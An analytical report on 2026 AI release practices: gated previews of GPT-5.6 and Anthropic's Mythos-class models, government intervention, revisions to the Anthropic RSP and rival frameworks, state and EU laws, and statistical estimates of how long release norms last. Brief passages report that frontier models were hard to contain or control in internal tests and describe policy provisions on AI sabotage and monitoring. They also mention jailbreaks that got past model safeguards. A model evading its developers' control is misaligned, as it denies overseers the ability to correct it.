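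No law required OpenAI to agree. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump had signed on 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, developers would be able to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. OpenAI followed a similar process before the scheme was in place.

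How voluntary this was is debatable. OpenAI made its decision while Anthropic's best models were offline under a government order, so it could easily see what might happen if it refused. But it began discussing the release with officials before that order, so fear of similar treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. OpenAI also cited safety. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three versions, had not produced a complete attack on Chrome or Firefox, but OpenAI thought benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model.

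The preview ended on 9 July, after testing by CAISI (the government centre that later assessed Kimi K3) and further meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI approval. A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and that Trump's order barred any mandatory licensing. The order says only that its section on releasing models does not authorise mandatory licensing, which left the Commerce Department free to try another law against Anthropic ten days later.

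It is also unclear what the testing changed. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with officials. OpenAI did not answer when Nextgov asked whether it had altered the models themselves, according to *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026).

| Limit on access | Basis | Time in force | What ended it |
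|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models for partners only | Anthropic's decision | 7 April to 9 June, 63 days | Fable 5's launch with new safeguards |
| Licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Export control law | 12 to 30 June, 18 days | A new classifier and talks with the government |
| GPT-5.6 for approved partners only | Government request | 26 June to 9 July, 13 days | Government testing and talks |
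| Mythos-level hacking ability for vetted users only | Anthropic's decision | Since 7 April, 242 days by 5 December | Still in force |

The government treated similar models differently. On 22 June, while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivalled Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted that the update met far less political resistance and made it harder to tell what had triggered the action against Anthropic. Some observers suspected that the government was hostile to Anthropic, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 weakens that explanation, though it talked to OpenAI privately before launch and only issued its order to Anthropic after launch. Webster called the American effort "somewhat confused".

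### Gemini 4 Carbon and models that stay inside

On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index while only selected users could try it. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis scored it nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The limited access doesn't show that Google was checking the model for harms, since a company may also start with a few customers when it lacks computing power or wants their comments.

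Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI would go further and not release the strongest models at all. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

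Anthropic's objection matters because it involves a different danger. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, mainly because other people might misuse them. Choosing users carefully reduces that risk, but it does much less to reduce the risk from a model that its own developer struggles to control, because the developer's staff would still use it. Internal use also produces none of the evidence from outside customers that a staged release is meant to collect.

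### Comparing 2026 with GPT-2

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) | GPT-5.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came in stages | Model size | Users and abilities | Users |
| Last step | Full weights | Hosted access, with some abilities blocked | Hosted access with safeguards |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Evidence for the next step | Studies of harm and a search for misuse | Attacks on the safeguards | Mostly unpublished testing |
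| Can the developer undo a step? | No | Yes | Yes |

Model size no longer determines the order of release. OpenAI held back all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) and then released them together, although it could have released the weaker ones first, as it did with GPT-2. Terra performed about as well overall as GPT-5.5, which was already available, so a strict test of marginal risk might have allowed its earlier release. Anthropic's plan to try its safeguards on an Opus model before using them on a Mythos-class one is closer to the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

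None of these developers planned to end by publishing weights. OpenAI gave up control of GPT-2 in its last step, whereas the last step in 2026 gave users accounts that the developer could still close. The public therefore gained less when a model passed each test, but a mistake would also do less harm.

The government's role is new. OpenAI chose its own dates and research partners for GPT-2, but in 2026 American officials could stop a model already on sale and influence who tried the next one. They had no published standard to apply. Under Trump's executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are advanced enough for the order to cover.

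The kind of evidence has also changed. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers asked what harm GPT-2 could do, and OpenAI published their results. Anthropic had already concluded that Mythos Preview could do serious harm, so the question for Fable 5 was whether people could get past its safeguards. That is a reasonable question for a hosted model, but the answer can change when someone finds a new technique. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure, so an agreed scale might have prevented the withdrawal.

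A hosted release can also be undone, as Anthropic showed within hours of receiving the letter. This makes it safer to take a release step early, but withdrawing a model can harm customers. Dawn reported that the sudden loss of Fable 5 increased interest in open-weight models, and that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on one marketplace fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. The restrictions can explain little of that fall, since they began only in mid-June. Cutting off access also does not take away what people have already made with a model, such as a working attack.

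### Staged release for some abilities, gated access for others

There is a good case for calling the 2026 launches staged releases. Developers admitted users in steps, with time between steps to look for problems, which meets the usual definition whether or not the weights are later released. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 launch a phased release and used the preview to check whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with normal work. The Information called such limited previews a new normal and compared GPT-5.6 to Mythos. The delay also serves the same purpose as in 2019, giving other people time to prepare.

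The delay was more useful this time because Glasswing partners could use it to repair specific flaws, whereas in 2019 it was hard to say how the public should prepare for GPT-2. But it was also short. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol 80 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting browser flaws while using about a third as many output tokens.

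The case against calling this a staged release is that a staged release eventually gives everyone what the first users had, and ordinary Fable 5 customers did not get Mythos 5's hacking skill. Anthropic has since made the separation more permanent. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of those levels. The programme covers Anthropic's most capable models and will include new ones as they appear, but it has no stage at which the public receives the hacking abilities blocked in Fable 5.

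GPT-5.6 was therefore a very quick release staged by group of users. Under the definition of a release norm used here, it was a revision, because OpenAI presented the preview from the start as a step toward general access. Mythos Preview was a reversal, because Anthropic withheld its strongest model from the public and did not plan to release it later. Fable 5 reversed the practice again for most uses but left the hacking abilities restricted.

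The GPT-3 API of 2020 is a closer precedent for those abilities than GPT-2, because OpenAI reviewed applicants, kept the weights and could cut customers off. But OpenAI had said it would broaden access and eventually dropped its waitlist, whereas Anthropic can admit more security professionals without ever opening the same abilities to everyone.

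## Do written safety frameworks and laws hold release practice in place?

By March 2026, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). California, New York and the European Union have put versions of the idea into law. A written framework should be a better guide to a company's future releases than the company's habits or its chief executive's remarks. But companies can rewrite their frameworks, and the laws mostly require them to explain the changes.

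### From a test result to a release decision

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy named abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping people build biological weapons, and Anthropic tested its new models for signs of them. If a model had one of these abilities, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before releasing it. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about stronger models.

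The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were adequate. Otherwise, Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirm that the model needed nothing stronger.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 that same month, without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Passing such tests does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies end. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it treated doubtful cases as if the model had crossed the threshold,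 and that it developed better classifiers to comply with ASL-3. This is the best evidence that a framework can change how a company releases a model, although it comes from the company itself.

Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, a model crossed it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its record of policy updates that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy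 removed the threshold.

A complete rewrite of the policy probably took much longer than two weeks, and the sabotage report partly served as an affirmative case, although the timing looks convenient. The episode shows more clearly that an if-then rule depends on someone deciding whether the "if" has happened, and that this person works for the company that would bear the burden.

### What replaced the promise to pause

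Anthropic also described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

The commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, widened it considerably. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

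Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment.

| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A requirement at a higher safety level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Requirements for the next levels | A roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
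| Account of the risks | Mainly reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, model behaviour and public policy. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because the company missed it.

Risk Reports must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. They cover models that the public can use and some that only Anthropic's staff can use. If the company relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Anthropic must also admit when the absolute risk is high, even if its models add little to the risk from rivals' models.

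The promises about rivals are in an appendix to the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

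Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or merely too secretive for Anthropic to judge. Anthropic says it fears this situation, which is also likely with several developers near the frontier. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what developers do collectively. If a careful company stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful company also loses influence and access to the strong models it needs for safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

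Anthropic adds that it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone, however much it spent. RAND, a research organisation, found that nobody could yet protect model weights from top-priority operations by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models became capable enough to need the higher levels. By early 2026, it thought American politics had moved toward competition and growth instead. It says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

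Williams and Freund describe another flaw in the old rules, which gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that it had crossed a threshold. Crossing one could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause. Without those consequences, Anthropic might report more candidly.

The weakness of the collective-action argument is that every developer can say that pausing would only help the others, and if they all say so, nobody pauses. A pause might also change what rivals and governments do. Williams and Freund note that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to deal with the collective problem. If a company reports that the risk is too high but goes ahead anyway, its report will get much less attention than a pause would.

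### Was it a broken promise?

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old commitments and that abandoning them would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He was glad that Anthropic had announced the change openly and in advance, but thought its reputation should still suffer. In a second article, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic could change any part of it at any time.

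Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. It followed the policy's rules for changes, which require the board to approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It also kept the ASL-3 safeguards, so the change did not weaken any protection already in place.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and say why. They thought the second would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much its models added to the risk. They preferred the third, but worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also accept that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was firmer than it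 was.

The defence works well for new thresholds, better tests and different safeguards, which readers should expect if they know a policy will develop. It works less well for removing the consequence that gave the thresholds their force. Still, the exception had been in print since 2023, and anyone who read the 2024 version closely could see that the promise depended on rivals. For predicting releases, whether Anthropic acted wrongly matters less than the fact that it could withdraw the promise without anyone else's consent, and did so before the promise had ever required a pause.

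### The new policy in its first nine months

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times by July. Most amendments were small. An April amendment let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic previously had to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance, but a July amendment reduced this to at least 200employees. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes since the previous report, so outsiders can at least follow them.

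Anthropic has met some of its roadmap goals early. One was to find ways around its own chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. This shows that a non-binding goal can produce work, but not that Anthropic would hold back a model if it missed one.

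A company can make major release decisions on grounds its framework doesn't cover. The thresholds in Anthropic's current RSP cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Yet Anthropic's strictest release decision of the year was to withhold Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which someone relying only on the RSP would not have predicted.

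Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo, describes two documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November, the company warned that it might be getting close to the policy's threshold for automated research. On 10 November, it indicated that the threshold should count as already met. The policy also counts a doubling of the pace of AI progress that Anthropic only expects, so the company could meet the threshold without a new discovery.

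Crossing the threshold does not alone stop a release. It mainly commits Anthropic to internal precautions, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development and having AI systems check them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic must also get outside review of a Risk Report on such models if readers of the public version could not judge the conclusions for themselves. The last report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027 and will be the first real test of that rule.

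Anthropic did pause on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes the release pause more narrowly, as a delay to some frontier models until Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse. The company may extend the training delay if it is unhappy with its progress in January.

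Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the training delay was a precaution and not a response to a particular danger, and neither article links it to the threshold. Anthropic therefore appears to have paused by choice, nine months after dropping its general promise to pause. This supports its claim that the new policy leaves it free to be cautious. But Anthropic can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and this one began eleven days after its shares started trading.

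### How other companies' frameworks deal with rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included a similar exception ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "high" ability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "critical" ability, which could open entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

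*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced the clause, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the requirements quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

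In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, because it thought the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible than the old one and praised its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment, because the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

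OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At this level, the highest in the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so the halt need not last long. By November the public could use a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The threshold led OpenAI to disclose the risk within a day of reaching its conclusion, but it did not keep such models off the market for long.

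Google DeepMind's framework has "critical capability levels" that work much like Anthropic's thresholds. In its February 2025 revision, the company warned that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That September it added harmful manipulation to the framework, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, so not all the frameworks have narrowed.

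Meta's February 2025 framework built the comparison with rivals into its thresholds. A model counted as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack in Meta's list of scenarios, and Meta would then stop developing it. If a model would significantly help with an attack without making it possible, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that was unacceptable can become acceptable once another tool makes the same harm possible, as it can under DeepSeek's policy.

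### What the laws require when a framework changes

The three main laws mostly hold in place the duty to have a framework and to disclose changes. They do less to hold release practice itself in place than might be expected, given that a company cannot revise a law that binds it.

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

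New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been the closest thing in American law to a rule on when a company may release a model. Legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the act close to California's law before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

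The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
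|---|---|---|---|
| When a company changes its framework | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days of a material change | Much the same | Record how and why; give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days |
| What the public sees | The framework, with limited redactions | Much the same | A summary, where needed to manage the risks |
| Test for going ahead with a model | None beyond the company's own framework | None beyond the company's own framework | The company must find the risks acceptable, by criteria it has set |
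| Published weights | Count as deployment, with the usual duties | Much the same | No exemption from the safety duties for the most advanced models |

None of these laws would have prevented Anthropic from removing its promise to pause. Anthropic published version 3.0 with a long explanation on the day it took effect, which is more than California requires when a company makes a material change. A company can explain that it is weakening a safeguard because its rivals have none, and SB 53 does not let the state reject that reason as inadequate.

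The laws may also give companies a reason to promise less. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so each ambitious promise in it adds legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two documents. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework and calls the RSP voluntary. OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go beyond them. The more ambitious promises are therefore in the documents that regulators have less power to enforce. Regulators still have some power over these documents, because SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

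Law has had one clear effect on what frameworks cover. The European Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for all four. Manipulation is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier. A company that finds the case for a risk weak can drop it from a voluntary policy, but not so easily if a regulator has listed it.

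All three sets of rules apply to open-weight models as well as closed ones. California defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, which covers publishing weights. The AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations do. The Code requires companies to protect the weights of such models from theft, but only until they publish the weights. A developer may therefore publish the weights of a strong model in California or Europe, but it has to assess the risks first.

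Whether these laws last depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers for a bill that would override many of them. An executive order can't override a state law, but an act of Congress can. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead proposes federal rules on risk assessment, testing, employee-level access for outside evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and the pace of development. Under the proposal, regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model that failed the requirements. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) notes that Amodei opposes a broad override of state laws.

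The proposal addresses one of Williams and Freund's criticisms, which was that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really faced a collective-action problem. Amodei now says voluntary commitments are not enough, and a law that bound every competitor would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

American presidents have changed course much faster than legislatures. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024, the department advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict publication for the time being. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights.

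President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office. In May 2025 his Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the export rule, two days before most companies had to comply. His AI Action Plan, released that July, encouraged open-weight models in the hope that they would become global standards based on American values, and left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

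The administration then became more worried about what the strongest models could do. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test theirs. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first. The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline came a month later.

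On 4 August, officials showed companies the voluntary testing framework that Trump had asked for in June. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, developers keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Axios reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

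The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and companies it had not invited to the briefings did not know its contents. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) also reports that a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the reviews. California requires a company to publish any material change to its framework within a month, but the federal government could rewrite its own framework without most developers finding out.

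The exemption covered American open models as well as strong Chinese ones, such as Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. A voluntary scheme would have been a poor way to reach Chinese developers, because companies join it to stay on good terms with the US government, and a source told Axios that China does not care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Critics worried about competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration probably did not want. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution inferred that officials feared a closed AI oligopoly more than they feared Chinese models.

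The administration has also considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered adding the models' developers to the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence.

Officials were already reconsidering the exemption when they presented the framework. At the briefing, they told industry executives they might extend the framework to open-weight models, The Daily Signal reported. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This accord on "super intelligence" covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

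These reversals mostly concerned closed models and what their developers had to report. Policy on open weights was steadier, even though the Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about much of AI policy. Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights, his export rule exempted published weights, Trump's Action Plan supported them, and the August framework did not restrict them. This consensus formed when open models were weaker, and the talks about extending the framework suggest that it is no longer secure.

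### China's rules for services and weights

China's binding rules also focus on services more than on weights. Its 2023 measures apply only to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and many of these services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. DeepSeek therefore needs approval for its chatbot in China, but the measures set no separate test for posting the same model's weights online.

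The government also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, which guides companies without binding them. It issued the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later, and has since moved on to a third. People expect guidance to change, so frequent revision is less of a problem than it would be for a promise. But guidance that changes this often gives developers little assurance that the state will keep tolerating open releases of ever stronger models.

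## How long have release norms and frameworks lasted?

Six release practices and promises since 2019 have dates clear enough to measure how long they lasted. Five have ended, the shortest after nine months and the longest after almost six years. The sixth, OpenAI's practice of offering its strongest model only as a hosted service, has lasted six and a half years so far.

The length of a spell depends on which events count as its start and end. The unfinished spell below runs to 6 December 2026.

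| Practice or promise | Start | End | Days | Coding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 | From the first published weights to the last |
| OpenAI publishes no new language-model weights | 5 November 2019 | 5 August 2025 | 2,100 | From the last GPT-2 weights to the gpt-oss weights |
| OpenAI offers its strongest model only as a hosted service | 11 June 2020 | Continuing | 2,369 | From the GPT-3 API until OpenAI publishes the weights of its strongest model |
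| Meta publishes the weights of its strongest model | 18 July 2023 | April 2026 | About 1,000 | From Llama 2 to the closed launch of Muse Spark |
| Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards are not ready | 19 September 2023 | 24 February 2026 | 889 | From the first safety policy to the first version without the general promise |
| DeepSeek opens its models without stated conditions | 20 January 2025 | 3 December 2026 | 682 | From R1 to the policy that sets conditions |

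Some of these choices are debatable. OpenAI finished GPT-2's staged release as planned, so that spell ended without a reversal. OpenAI's years without new weights begin in November 2019, although it had no new model to withhold until June 2020. The hosted-only spell includes OpenAI's waitlist period, and it continues past the release of gpt-oss because OpenAI had stronger models. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 without publishing its weights, but it did not offer the model in any other form, so Meta's spell continues until Muse Spark.

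Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards counts as one spell because the company kept it through several rewordings. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the October 2024 version as maintaining the promise, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated it in May 2025. The press also treated February 2026 as the break. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* called the new policy a dramatic shift from the earlier promise to delay dangerous development.

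### Five endings in twenty years

The six spells add up to about 7,300 days, or 20 years. This total exceeds the calendar time they covered because several practices ran at the same time, just as testing ten light bulbs for a year counts as ten bulb-years.

The simplest estimate assumes a constant rate, meaning that every practice has the same chance of ending in any given month, however old it is.

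1. Five endings divided by 20 years gives 0.25 endings a year.
2. The mean life is 1 divided by 0.25, or 4 years.
3. The chance that a practice survives for t years is e^(−0.25t). This falls to one half after about 2.8 years, which is the median life.

The median is shorter than the mean because a few very long-lasting practices raise the mean. At this rate, a practice has about a 22% chance of ending within the next year, whether it began last month or in 2020.

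OpenAI's unfinished spell adds 6.5 years to the total but no ending. If λ is the unknown yearly rate at which practices end, a practice survives for t years with probability e^(−λt). We multiply this by λ for each finished spell, because we also saw the practice end, but not for the unfinished one, because we know only that it has survived so far. Multiplying the results for all six spells gives λ⁵e^(−20λ), which is largest when λ is 5/20.

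Other ways of handling the unfinished spell give misleading answers. Leaving it out would reduce the total to 13.5 years and the mean to 2.7, making practices look shorter-lived than they are, because the longest-lasting ones are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting it as ended on 6 December would give six endings and a mean of 3.3 years.

Five endings in 20 years of combined spells are too few to estimate the mean life precisely. The 95% range runs from about 1.7 to 12.3 years. If the mean were 1.7 years, we would expect 11.7 endings and would see five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If it were 12.3 years, we would expect 1.6 endings and would see five or more only 2.5% of the time. Most of today's practices would be gone within two years at the low end of the range, but would outlast the decade at the high end.

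### Changing one coding choice

DeepSeek's ending is the most doubtful of the five, because the December policy is only a revision under the definition of a release norm. The table lists the spell as ended because the spell measures unconditional openness.

If DeepSeek's spell, a disputed case among the six, is counted as unfinished, four spells ended in the same 20 years. The rate of endings falls to 0.2 a year, the mean life rises by a year to 5 years, and the median rises to 3.5 years. The 95% range for the mean becomes roughly 2 to 18 years.

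In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to define each safety level by the time it reached the one below. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had dropped this promise without clearly saying so, because it applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 before fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had since changed how the levels worked. Obsolete later added that a marked-up copy of the policy did discuss the change.

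The complaint has some basis. In the changelog for version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic said it had decided not to keep a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. But on its public updates page, Anthropic calls the version minor and mentions only the replacement commitment. Someone who thinks the original bargain ended with version 2.1 would say it lasted 559 days rather than 889.

| Coding choice | Combined years | Endings | Mean life in years | Median in years |
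|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table of spells | 20.0 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek's openness continues | 20.0 | 4 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Leave out GPT-2, which finished as planned | 19.3 | 4 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic's promise ended in March 2025 | 19.1 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Add two short closures from 2026 | 20.7 | 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Moving a date by almost a year barely changes the result, but adding or removing an ending changes it a good deal. DeepSeek had published weights before R1, but starting its spell a year earlier would also have little effect, raising the mean only from 4.0 to 4.2 years. Disputes over whether a practice ended at all therefore deserve more attention than those over exactly when.

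### Well-known cases and missing ones

The last row of the table adds Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed, which lasted about six months, and Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos-class models to partners, which lasted 63 days. Both count as practices that began and then ended, provided Meta had no model stronger than Muse Spark in service that October. Including them lowers the mean to 3 years, and the method has no rule for whether to include them.

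Leaving out uneventful cases has the opposite effect. A company that has always kept its best models on its own servers makes no news by continuing to do so. Suppose three such companies had each done this for three years. Including them would add nine years and no endings, raising the mean to 5.8 years.

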